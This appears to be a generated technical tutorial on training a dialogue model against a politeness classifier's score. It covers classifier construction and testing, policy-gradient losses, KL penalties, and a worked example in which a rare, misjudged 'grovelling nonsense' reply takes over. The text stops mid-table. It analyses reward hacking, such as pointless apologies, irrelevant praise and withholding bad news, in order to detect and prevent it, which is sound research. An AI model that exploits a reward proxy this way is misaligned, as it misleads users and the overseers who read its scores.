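# Steering a language model's style with a classifier as reward: politeness control and its failures

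## What it means to steer style with a classifier's score

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and so to each possible reply in a conversation. Steering its style means shifting those probabilities towards replies with a certain manner, such as politeness, while keeping the replies relevant to the conversation. One way to do this uses a style classifier, a second model that outputs the probability that a text has a given style. For politeness, this output is called the politeness score and runs from 0 (rude) to 1 (polite). Developers can use the score to reward the language model during training, to label its training data, or to select and shape its replies as it produces them. Niu and Bansal tried all three on film dialogue in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (2018).

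The method is useful when paired examples are scarce. If a developer had a large collection of plain replies, each paired with a polite version, they could treat the task as translation and train a model to turn one into the other. Researchers have done this for modern and Shakespearean English, but such pairs usually do not exist for polite conversation. Niu and Bansal had two unconnected collections instead. One held about 245,000 short exchanges from film scripts, which show how people answer each other but carry no politeness ratings. The other held requests from Wikipedia's editors and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, which people had rated for politeness but which came without replies. A classifier trained on the requests can score the film lines and any new reply that the language model produces. The method therefore depends on how well the classifier predicts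 the raters' judgements of text they never saw.

### Politeness in words and in context

Most computational work on politeness starts from the theory that the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in 1987. Its central notion is face, a person's public self-image. A request threatens the listener's face because it intrudes on their freedom to do as they like; a criticism threatens it because people want approval. Politeness, on this account, is what speakers do to soften such threats. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the four strategies that Brown and Levinson distinguished, and a cold room is enough to illustrate them:

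- **Bald on-record:** the speaker is direct ("Close the window").
- **Positive politeness:** the speaker affirms the listener or the bond between them ("You're a star, could you get the window for us?").
- **Negative politeness:** the speaker plays down the imposition ("Sorry to bother you, but could you possibly close the window?").
- **Off-record:** the speaker only hints ("It's chilly in here").

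The choice depends on the social distance between the two people (D), the power the listener holds over the speaker (P), and the size of the imposition (R). Brown and Levinson added these to get a single weight, W = D + P + R, and expected speakers to choose more cautious strategies as W rises. For example, asking a new employer for a month's leave calls for more caution than asking a friend for a pen.

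Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, tested how readers perceive such strategies. They collected the ratings that Niu and Bansal later used, and averaged them across the Wikipedia requests containing each marker of politeness. The average request scores 0 on their scale, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

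| Marker | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." | 0.78 |
| Indirectness | "By the way, where did you find…" | 0.63 |
| "Please" inside the sentence | "Could you please say more…" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could/Would you…" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you…" | 0.36 |
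| Hedge | "I suggest we start with…" | 0.14 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings…" | −0.30 |
| Direct start | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

Markers often occur together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of any one marker. They do show why a list of polite words will not work as a classifier. Raters find "please" polite in the middle of a sentence, where it usually belongs to an indirect question. At the start, it usually introduces a command and can seem insincere.

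Context outside the sentence, such as power and culture, also matters. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who won election as administrators wrote less polite requests afterwards, while those who lost became more polite, much as a theory that links politeness to power would predict. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, studied taarof, the Persian system of ritual courtesy in which people decline offers they mean to accept and make offers they expect others to decline. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying, so warm thanks are the wrong answer. The researchers tested several language models on scenarios like this. Polite Guard, an open-source politeness classifier from Intel, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite. Where the situation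 called for taarof, only 41.7% of Llama 3's replies met Persian expectations, against 81.8% for native speakers.

The gap still matters even though Llama 3 is now an old model, because it concerns the classifier, which passed replies that an Iranian listener would find wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The same doubt applies to Niu and Bansal's classifier. It scores each reply without the line before it, and it was trained on ratings from people living in the United States who had to imagine each request as an email from a co-worker.

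### Policy, reward and proxy

The terms used for training against such a score come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve behaviour by trying actions and scoring the results. The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a line x, it assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to each possible reply y. The policy produces a reply, and some procedure gives the reply a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable. Nobody has to supply an ideal reply, so this suits a problem without paired examples. A classifier can score any reply, including one that no person has written.

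Training of this kind can carry the policy a long way from its starting point. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model as it was before style training, the reference model, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). To estimate it, one draws replies from the policy, takes for each the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, and averages the results:

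KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], over replies y drawn from π

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is measured in nats and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the reference model replies politely to a certain line of dialogue half the time. A policy that produces only those polite replies, in the same proportions as before, has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. A policy that always gives one stock polite reply, to which the reference model gave a probability of one in a thousand, has a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The two policies might earn the same politeness score, but only the first still produces varied replies. Many training methods therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward.

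The developer wants replies that people find polite and that still make sense in the conversation. Asking people to judge every reply produced in training would take far too long, so the politeness score is used as a proxy, a measurable substitute for their judgement. Niu and Bansal published a random sample of film lines with their scores, and most look reasonable. "I appreciate that" scored near 1 and an insult near 0. But "they were in a car accident" scored 0.10, apparently because the news is bad, and "excuse me, does that flask belong to this man?" scored 0.03.

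Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A classifier that wrongly gives high scores to one sentence in a hundred is good enough for sorting film scripts, because nobody wrote the lines with a classifier in mind and its mistakes on them are accidents. When the classifier's score is used as a reward, training makes that kind of sentence more probable each time the policy produces it.

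### Three uses of one classifier

The question "What's your name?" shows how the uses differ. Niu and Bansal chose it as an example of a question that leaves little room for courtesy. The natural answer is "My name is" followed by the name. An answer that thanks the questioner for asking and then offers a "humble name" is nominally more polite but absurd in conversation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier scores the plain answer 0.55 and the ornate one 0.97.

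When the classifier's score is used as a reward in training, it determines how strongly each update favours the answer the model has just produced. Niu and Bansal subtracted a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the score, so that polite replies became more likely and rude ones less likely. With that baseline, the plain answer earns 0.05 and the ornate one 0.47, so each appearance of the ornate answer is reinforced more than nine times as strongly. On its own, this reward would teach the model to grovel. As a counterweight, Niu and Bansal also kept training the model to reproduce the replies in the film scripts, where characters mostly just give their names. Their stated aim was a reply as polite and natural as the context allows. Whether training achieves it depends on the balance between the two objectives.

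When the classifier is used as a source of labels, it scores each reply in the film scripts once, before training starts. The developer attaches that score to the line the reply answers, and the language model learns to associate scores near 1 with polite replies and scores near 0 with rude ones. Later the developer requests a level of politeness by supplying a score. After "What's your name?", a score of 1.0 should produce something like the most courteous film replies to similar questions, and 0.0 something curt or hostile. Because the classifier never scores the model's own replies, training doesn't push the model to find odd replies that score well. The classifier's errors still enter the training data, where the line about the car accident is labelled as rude. The requested score also applies when the question hardly permits that level of politeness, as when someone asks for a name.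 But one model can cover the whole range from rude to polite, whereas Niu and Bansal's reward pushes in a single direction.

The score can filter or guide generation without changing the dialogue model. The simplest filter takes, for example, sixteen candidate answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the ornate answer is among them, the filter will keep that one. A filter that only discards answers below 0.5 would let the plain one through. Niu and Bansal filtered existing text instead. Their program took all the film replies that scored at least 0.8 and picked the one whose words best matched the conversation. When asked "What's your name?", such a program might return a polite sentence that contains the word "name" but doesn't answer the question.

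They also trained a separate language model only on film lines that scored above 0.8 for politeness, then averaged its word probabilities with those of the dialogue model at every step. Half the influence on each word therefore came from a model with no access to the conversation. In their tests with human raters, retrieval and averaging both made replies less relevant, while the reward and the labels made replies more polite without a significant loss of relevance.

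### Where current assistants get their tone

People mostly control the tone of today's assistants by asking for it. The developer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message, and the user adds their own preferences. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* describes a menu of ready-made styles, including Professional, Friendly, Efficient and Cynical, and shows answers to the same questions in each. On whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient answer gives the facts in a few flat sentences, and the Cynical answer adds that most people cannot keep a houseplant alive. Saved memories and instructions in the conversation can override the chosen style. In December 2025 OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, each of which can be set to more, less or default, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic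 ChatGPT's responses are*. To the user, these controls look much like style labels, since the user picks a level and the model writes accordingly.

A model can follow such instructions because of its earlier training, in which the closest counterpart to the politeness classifier is the reward model. Developers show people two or more replies to the same prompt, record which they prefer, and train a model to predict the choice. Its output then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, as the politeness score does. A reward model covers far more than one style, and its training data usually include replies from the kind of model it will later score, while the Wikipedia requests used to train the politeness classifier included none. The reward model is still a proxy, and so are the choices it is trained to predict.

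In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and three language models write feedback on performances of varying quality. People stopped hedging when the performance was good, but the models continued, which could lead a listener to mistake sincere praise for faint praise. Human evaluators still preferred the models' feedback to the human feedback in 66% of comparisons. The preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in their mix of politeness strategies, so a reward model fitted to these choices would probably do little to discourage the hedging.

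Developers still use rewards for a single style. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, bookish manner. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward also favoured metaphors about goblins, which then spread to replies that didn't use the personality.

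## Building a politeness classifier and testing it before use

A developer who plans to reward politeness needs a classifier first, and its faults are easiest to find before the language model's training begins. The developer collects text that people have rated for politeness, trains a classifier to predict the ratings, measures its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and reads through its errors.

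### The rated text

Niu and Bansal took their ratings from the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built from 4,353 requests on Wikipedia and 6,604 on Stack Exchange. Every request has exactly two sentences, the second ending in a question mark, to give raters some context and limit the influence of length. Five people rated each request by moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because some raters use the whole slider and others stay near the middle, the researchers put each person's ratings on a common scale before averaging the five.

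The raters often disagreed, which the average scores don't show. The researchers sorted the requests by score into four equal groups and counted how often all five raters agreed that a request was polite or that it was impolite. On Wikipedia, all five agreed on 62% of the least polite quarter and 51% of the most polite, but on only 8% and 3% of the two quarters in between. The researchers therefore left the middle half out of the data for their classifier. This gave them 1,089 polite and 1,089 impolite requests from Wikipedia, and 1,651 of each from Stack Exchange.

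Dropping the middle makes the task cleaner, but it leaves the classifier untested on text of middling politeness, which makes up most conversation. The classifier still scores such text. Its score is the probability that a text belongs to the polite class, not a measure of how polite the text is, so a bare "thanks" may outscore a more elaborate courtesy because it is more certain to belong to that class. When Niu and Bansal sorted film lines, they called a line polite only above 0.8 and rude only below 0.2. The reward has no such thresholds, so a rise from 0.55 to 0.65 increases it as much as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95.

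Raters disagree about politeness partly because of who they are. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 506 people in the United States rate the politeness of 3,718 work emails from 1 to 5. Some emails came from the archives of the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.43. Rewriting raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.6. Raters aged 50 to 54 rated the same email about 0.3 points higher than raters aged 18 to 25, Black raters about 0.2 higher than Asian raters, and people with a degree about 0.14 lower than people with only a high school education. These differences are smaller than the effect of rewriting but large enough that a different pool of raters would produce a somewhat different classifier.

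The rewritten emails were also 26% longer than the originals, so a classifier trained on them could learn to treat length as a sign of politeness.

### The 2018 classifier

Niu and Bansal combined two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a CNN. The classifier first replaces each word with a list of 300 numbers that reflects how people use the word. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the sentence forwards and backwards and produces a vector h for each position, which also depends on the words around it. The CNN (convolutional neural network) then slides a set of filters along the sentence. At each position i, a filter looks at a window of u neighbouring vectors and computes

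c_i = f(m · h_{i:i+u−1} + b)

where m and b are learned weights and f is a simple non-linear function. The network keeps only the largest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the sentence. A final layer turns these maxima into two probabilities, polite and rude, and the first of them is the politeness score.

Keeping only each filter's maximum response suits the task, since a single "thank you" can determine how polite a request sounds. But a filter that responds to thanks may respond just as strongly when there is no reason for thanks.

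Aubakirova and Bansal (2016) had already built a version without the LSTM in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*. They also re-ran the linear classifier of Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, which adds up weights for single words and for politeness strategies such as apologising. All the models in the table were trained only on Wikipedia requests, and guessing would score 50%. The human figures come from the original study, which collected three new ratings per request and checked whether their average fell on the same side as the average of the first five.

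| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 86.7% | 80.9% |
| LSTM-CNN | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| CNN | 85.8% | 66.4% |
| Linear, words and politeness strategies | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| Linear, single words only | 80.9% | 64.6% |

The two neural networks perform about equally on Wikipedia, where they differ by three or four requests in a test set of about 436. On Stack Exchange, the LSTM-CNN's 3.8-point advantage amounts to about 125 of the 3,302 requests, all of which were used for testing. The LSTM-CNN closes about 95% of the gap between guessing and human accuracy on Wikipedia, but only about 65% on Stack Exchange.

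The second column matters more for film dialogue because it measures accuracy on a kind of text absent from training. But Stack Exchange is still similar to Wikipedia. The text from both sites consists of written requests between strangers working on something together, while film scripts are full of answers, jokes, threats and occasional stage directions. The accuracy on film lines is unknown because Niu and Bansal had no human ratings of those lines, and it could easily be below 70%. Their only comparison with human judgments on film conversations uses averages across six dialogue systems, which can't show how often an individual score is wrong.

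Because rated text was scarce, Niu and Bansal retrained the classifier on the whole corpus before using it as a reward. The extra data probably improved it, but no rated requests remained to test it on. The accuracies of 85.0% and 70.2% were measured before this retraining, so they are not those of the classifier that trained the dialogue model.

### What the errors would teach

Niu and Bansal published thirteen film lines from near the two ends of the scale. Among them, "they were in a car accident" scored 0.10, and the earlier question about the flask, which begins with "excuse me", scored 0.03. Both scores are low enough for Niu and Bansal to count the lines as rude, which looks wrong.

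With the baseline of 0.5, the two lines get rewards of −0.40 and −0.47, so training would make them less probable whenever the policy produced them. A single line hardly matters, but other replies share whichever feature caused its score, so what the policy learns depends on that feature.

The word "accident" probably explains the first line's low score. Wikipedia requests that contain negative words get slightly lower ratings (−0.13 on average), and in those requests the words are often part of a complaint or an accusation, but in film dialogue they may just report a misfortune. A policy rewarded by this classifier would learn to withhold bad news. If asked why two guests are late, it would get a higher reward for saying that they are on their way than for mentioning the crash.

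The low score for the line about the flask has at least two possible explanations. The line is a direct question, and direct questions on Wikipedia average −0.27, so the policy might learn to stop asking them. Or "excuse me" may itself count as rude, perhaps because editors use it to open a protest, and the policy would then learn to avoid a courteous phrase. Another line in the sample, the plainly sarcastic "oh, well, excuse me all to hell", scored 0.02. A developer can find out which explanation holds by rescoring the question without "excuse me", and then with a softer opening such as "could you tell me whether". The low score may even be right if the speaker is a policeman making an accusation, but the classifier's input doesn't include the scene.

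A reasonable score can also reinforce the wrong behavior. One line in the sample reports how many of something are in Los Angeles and ends with "nice work, though". It scored 0.98, presumably because of the compliment, and would earn a reward of 0.48. A policy could earn about the same reward by adding praise to replies that have nothing to do with anyone's work.

Niu and Bansal also calculated which words contributed most to the reward for replies sampled during training, and "smart", "sir" and "sorry" stood out. These words are real signs of politeness, but a policy can add "sorry" to a reply even when there is nothing to apologise for.

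The content of a sentence can outweigh its manner even in a more accurate classifier. In *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) scored pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one informal and one formal. In 81% of the English pairs, both versions received the same label, polite or impolite. For example, the classifier labeled the formal "Why do they attempt to sound British?" impolite, like its casual version. That label is fair because the question is hostile, but this sensitivity to content means that a policy can often raise its score more by changing what it says than how it says it.

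### Other languages and dialects

Srinivasan and Choi fine-tuned a multilingual language model on 1,926 English requests from the Stanford corpus, and the resulting classifier reached 89.2% accuracy on English. They then tested it on Wikipedia requests in nine other languages, rated by native speakers. Its accuracy averaged 80.8%, ranging from 86.8% in Hindi to 66.8% in Russian. Human accuracy was around 90%, and the classifier fell at least ten points short of it in six of the nine languages. Translating the requests into English first did not help on average. Most politeness markers correlated with ratings in the same direction in every language. Among the exceptions, the Spanish counterparts of "please" did not correlate with higher ratings, although errors in the automatic word matching could explain this.

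Even within English, British and American ratings of the same phrases differ systematically, although they correlate highly, according to *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025). Dialect may be a larger problem. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues gave reward models matched texts in African American Language and mainstream white American English. The models' agreement with human preferences was about 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts, and they often scored those texts below their mainstream counterparts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes similar bias in toxicity classifiers. A politeness classifier with this bias would train a model to abandon the dialect, and the change would appear as an improvement in the politeness score.

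### Language models as judges

A developer can now ask a general language model whether a text is polite instead of training a classifier. Srinivasan and Choi tried this by asking GPT-3 "Is this request polite?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". GPT-3 correctly classified 80.8% of English requests without any training on the corpus.

Newer models can attempt a harder task, identifying which of Brown and Levinson's four strategies a sentence uses. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* compared a language model's answers with human labels on two sets of sentences. The first set contained remarks from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and rewritten versions of those remarks. The model matched the human label on 91% of 43 items. The comparison left out the set's other nine items, on which the two human labellers disagreed, and these were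 presumably the hardest.

On the second set, 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's experiment, agreement fell to 70%. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of 14 off-record hints. The researchers attribute this to missing information. Zhao and Hawkins's labellers knew what the speaker really thought, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a veiled criticism when the speaker had privately given the performance 0 out of 3. The judge was given only the remark. The explanation is plausible, and the same limit would apply to any reward computed from the reply alone, which would give little credit for tactful hints but always count an explicit "thank you" or "if you don't mind".

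Models that write polite text already tend towards explicit politeness. Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedged their praise even when told simply to be informative. Their vocabulary also differed from people's, with people writing "awesome" where models wrote "fabulous". The models' replies were also more formulaic. A simple classifier could tell which of four goals the writer had been given about 70% of the time for models, compared with 40% for people.

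Language models drafted the strategy labels behind this comparison, and Zhao and Hawkins corrected them by hand. They measured differences between sets of labels with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The corrected labels for human and model replies differed by 0.023. The uncorrected labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from the corrected ones by 0.026, and those from GPT-4.1 by 0.073. The labelling errors were therefore at least as large as the effect under study, which made the corrections essential. The labelling models also labelled the same words differently in similar replies and sometimes invented strategies that were not on the list. Both are older models, but a developer who uses a newer one still has to check it in the same way.

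### An acceptance test

None of the accuracies above shows how a classifier will perform as a reward. Accuracy is an average in which each text counts according to how often it occurs:

accuracy = sum over all texts y of p(y) × (1 if the classifier is right about y, otherwise 0)

For ordinary text, p(y) reflects what people write. Training changes p(y) by making high-scoring replies more common, including those the classifier scores highly by mistake.

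Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a thousand of a model's replies ends with a pointless apology. People find these replies irritating, but the classifier wrongly rates them all as polite. It is right about 90% of the rest, so its accuracy on the model's ordinary replies is 89.9%. A test set of 436 replies would probably contain no examples of the fault. If training raises the share of pointless apologies to 60%, the same classifier's accuracy falls to 36%. Moving from Wikipedia to Stack Exchange is a much milder test, because nobody on Stack Exchange was writing to raise a politeness score.

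Before a classifier becomes a reward, it should therefore pass four checks:

1. Test the final version of the classifier on replies from the model that is about to be trained. People from the intended audience should rate the replies with the preceding line in view, and the sample should include middling ones. The standard to aim for is how well one rater predicts the average of the others.
2. Compare several replies to the same line. Training favours whichever of them scores highest, so the classifier needs to rank them as the raters do.
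3. Change one feature at a time. The score should rise when a blunt sentence becomes courteous. It should stay roughly the same when good news becomes bad news, when the reply gets longer, or when the same sentence appears in another dialect.
4. Search for high scores. Generate about a thousand replies to each of several dozen lines and have people rate the top scorers, along with handwritten replies full of needless thanks and apologies. If raters like these no better than replies with moderate scores, the classifier is not ready.

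The fourth check comes closest to the conditions of training. In the example above, a thousand replies for each line would have about a 63% chance of including at least one pointless apology, and sorting by score would put it near the top. But sampling finds only faults that the untrained model already produces occasionally. Training can introduce new ones, so people need to keep rating the top-scoring replies while it runs.

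## Training the language model against the classifier's score

Niu and Bansal trained their dialogue model with policy gradient, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The politeness classifier stays fixed throughout.

### One training step

Each step starts from a line x in a film script:

1. The policy produces a reply, drawing each word at random according to its current probabilities.
2. The classifier scores the reply, which gives the reward R.
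3. The algorithm subtracts the baseline R_b, here 0.5.
4. If the result is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of every word in the reply. If it is negative, the algorithm lowers them. A larger result means a larger change.

Written as a loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce, this is

L_RL = −(R − R_b) Σ log p(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, x)

where y_t is the t-th word of the sampled reply and the sum runs over all its words. The counterweight is the ordinary training loss on y*, the scriptwriter's reply to the same line:

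L_ML = −Σ log p(y*_t | y*_1 … y*_{t−1}, x)

The total loss is L = L_ML + λ L_RL, a combination Niu and Bansal borrowed from work on text summarisation. They set the style weight λ to 2.0 after light tuning.

Suppose the baseline R_b is 0.5, λ is 2, and the policy produces a reply that scores R = 0.9. Then λ(R − R_b) = 0.8, so the reply adds −0.8 Σ log p to the loss. The model learns from it as it would from a line of film dialogue, but at 80% of the weight. A reply that scores 0.1 adds +0.8 Σ log p, and training on it makes that reply less likely, with the same weight. Since scores stay between 0 and 1, no reply can have more weight than a line of film dialogue.

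The effect on a single word is small. Suppose at some point in the reply the policy gave "sir" a probability of 20% and "mate" 80%, and sampled "sir". With a step size of 0.1 applied directly to the model's raw scores for the two words, one update raises "sir" to about 22% if the whole reply scored 0.9, and lowers it to about 18% if the reply scored 0.1.

Every word in a reply gets the same reward, whether or not it affects politeness. If "Sorry, the shop closes at nine" scores well, "nine" becomes more probable along with "sorry". Over many replies this mostly averages out, because "nine" appears in rude replies too, but it makes learning slow and noisy. Later researchers tried to direct the reward to the words that affect the score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, a 2022 paper on changing a text's style, keeps the baseline of 0.5 but rewards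 only the words that most influence the classifier, and gives nothing to words that carry content. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) scores the text after each word and rewards that word for the change in score. This requires the classifier to score unfinished sentences, which it may do badly if it was trained on complete requests.

Training on the film replies limits how far the reward can change the policy. Suppose ordinary replies score 0.5 on average, and the policy starts giving one stock reply half the time. This reply scores 1 and never occurs in the scripts. The average reward rises by 0.25, which lowers the total loss by 0.5 at λ = 2. But every reply in the scripts is now half as probable, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to L_ML, so the total loss rises. At λ = 4, the same gain in reward would lower the loss by 1.0, more than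 offsetting the increase in L_ML. A real network can't shift its probabilities this neatly, but the calculation shows how much depends on λ, which Niu and Bansal tuned lightly.

### The choice of baseline

Without a baseline, even a reply that scores 0.1 has a positive reward, so its words would become more probable each time the policy produced it. Training could still work, because polite replies would gain more and all the probabilities must add up to 1. In fact, subtracting a constant makes no difference to the average update. The constant multiplies the average gradient of log p(y), and that average is zero:

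Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0, summing over all replies y

What the baseline changes is the noise. With a good one, fewer samples are enough to show which replies are better than usual.

Niu and Bansal chose 0.5 because the Stanford corpus contains almost equal numbers of polite and rude requests. It also suited the dialogue model, whose replies scored 0.49 on average before politeness training, so at first the pushes up and down roughly cancelled.

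They also tried a self-critical baseline, in which the policy produces a second reply by taking the most probable word at every step, and that reply's score becomes R_b. A sampled reply is then reinforced only if it scores as more polite than the second reply. For example, if the second reply scores 0.7 and the sampled reply 0.6, the constant baseline gives +0.1 and reinforces the sampled reply, while the self-critical baseline gives −0.1 and discourages it.

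The constant baseline led to better replies. Niu and Bansal speculated that the self-critical version makes replies as polite as possible, and so usually converges on a few very polite, very generic ones. They gave no measurements of this, and the explanation is incomplete because both versions push towards the highest scores. The best guess depends on the line x but not on the sampled reply, so by the argument above it leaves the average update unchanged too.

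The baselines more likely differ in efficiency. The self-critical baseline rises as the policy improves, so it keeps separating very polite replies from fairly polite ones. Once most replies score above 0.5, the constant baseline reinforces nearly everything the policy produces, which makes those differences harder to pick out. If so, the constant baseline gave better replies because it was less effective at maximising the classifier's score.

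### A penalty for leaving the reference model

L_ML needs a human reply to every line. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did without one by anchoring the policy to the reference model instead. Their form of the reward has since become standard:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here r is the score from the classifier or reward model, ρ is the reference model (π_ref in the earlier formula), and β is the KL coefficient. Averaged over the policy's replies, the second term is β times the KL divergence. A reply that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses β ln 10, or about 2.3β.

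Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's replies varied and close to the kind of text on which r is reliable. It was also part of the task in their style experiments, where they asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

The best possible policy under this reward has a simple formula. For a given line x, define

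π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β ln [ π*(y) / ρ(y) ] + β ln Z

Training tries to maximise the average of r(y) − β ln [π(y)/ρ(y)] over replies drawn from π. Substituting for r(y), the ρ terms cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π* ∝ ρ·exp(r/β).

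This proof follows Dymetman (2026), *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Dymetman notes that physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann distribution and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result with calculus. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior belief about what a reply should look like and exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward.

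### How a rare reply can take over

Suppose, with invented figures, that only three replies to a line are possible. The reference model gives a plain reply 70% of the time, with a reward of 0. It gives a courteous reply 29.9% of the time, with a reward of 2. One time in a thousand it produces grovelling nonsense, which the classifier misjudges and rewards with 8. The formula gives the best policy for each β:

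| β | Plain | Courteous | Grovelling nonsense | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 58% | 41% | 0.6% | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 45% | 52% | 3% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 12% | 38% | 51% | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 8.0 | 6.9 |

Down to β = 2, the penalty works as the developer hoped. The courteous reply becomes more common and the plain one less common, while nonsense is still rare enough to miss in a small sample. Halving β again, to 1, makes nonsense the most common reply. The same change more than triples the average reward, so a developer who watched only that number would think the run had gone well.

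The change is abrupt because the reward is in an exponent. The nonsense becomes more likely than the courteous reply when exp(6/β) exceeds 299, the ratio between their original probabilities, which happens when β falls below 6/ln 299, or about 1.05. Making the nonsense rarer lowers this threshold only slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio. If the nonsense were a hundred times rarer, at one reply in 100,000, it would still become more likely than the courteous reply once β fell below about 0.58.

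Lowering β to zero removes the penalty, and the best policy then gives only the reply with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, so the collapse is a separate problem from the classifier's mistakes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's own probability of producing that outcome, so that outcomes end up in proportion to their rewards. This would keep some variety, but in the example, with rewards of 0, 2 and 8, the nonsense would still make up 80% of replies.

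The formula describes the policy that training moves toward, but a real run may stop well before reaching it. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the best possible ones after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of it. A policy also can't learn from a rare reply until it produces one. A run may therefore look healthy because it hasn't reached the nonsense yet.

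Runs with the same β can also end at different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training. They raised it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Their targets for the two style tasks were 6 and 10 nats. These are fairly loose, since a policy at 10 nats could always give the same reply, one that the reference model produced only once in 22,000 tries.

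### Probability or log-odds

A developer can base the reward on the classifier's score or on the score's log-odds. Niu and Bansal used the politeness score p itself, which stays between 0 and 1. Ziegler and colleagues, who used a classifier of product reviews as their reward, took the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no upper or lower limit. The reward models behind current assistants are closer to log-odds, since they usually produce unbounded scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

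The choice between log-odds and probabilities matters most at the top of the scale. If the rewards of 0, 2 and 8 in the example are log-odds, the corresponding politeness scores are 0.5, 0.88 and 0.9997. The nonsense then beats the courteous reply by 6 in log-odds but by only 0.12 in probability.

A fairer comparison of the probability and the log-odds as rewards sets β separately for each, so that both favour courteous over plain replies equally strongly. At the same β, the penalty would limit the effect of the probability more, because its range is much smaller. Log-odds at β = 1 multiply the odds of courteous over plain replies by about 7.4, as does the probability at β ≈ 0.19. At these settings, the best policy for the probability reward produces 24% plain, 76% courteous and 0.5% nonsense replies, while the best policy for log-odds produces 51% nonsense.

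A reward between 0 and 1 can't increase the odds of one reply over another by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so it is useful only if β isn't too small.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* for a third form, the logarithm of the probability. For a classifier's score p, this makes the best policy proportional to ρ·p^(1/β). At β = 1 this is exactly Bayes' rule, so the policy produces the replies the reference model would give, conditional on their being polite. The table shows how much each form multiplies a reply's odds at β = 1 when its score rises.

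| Rise in score | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 1.09 | 10 | 11 |
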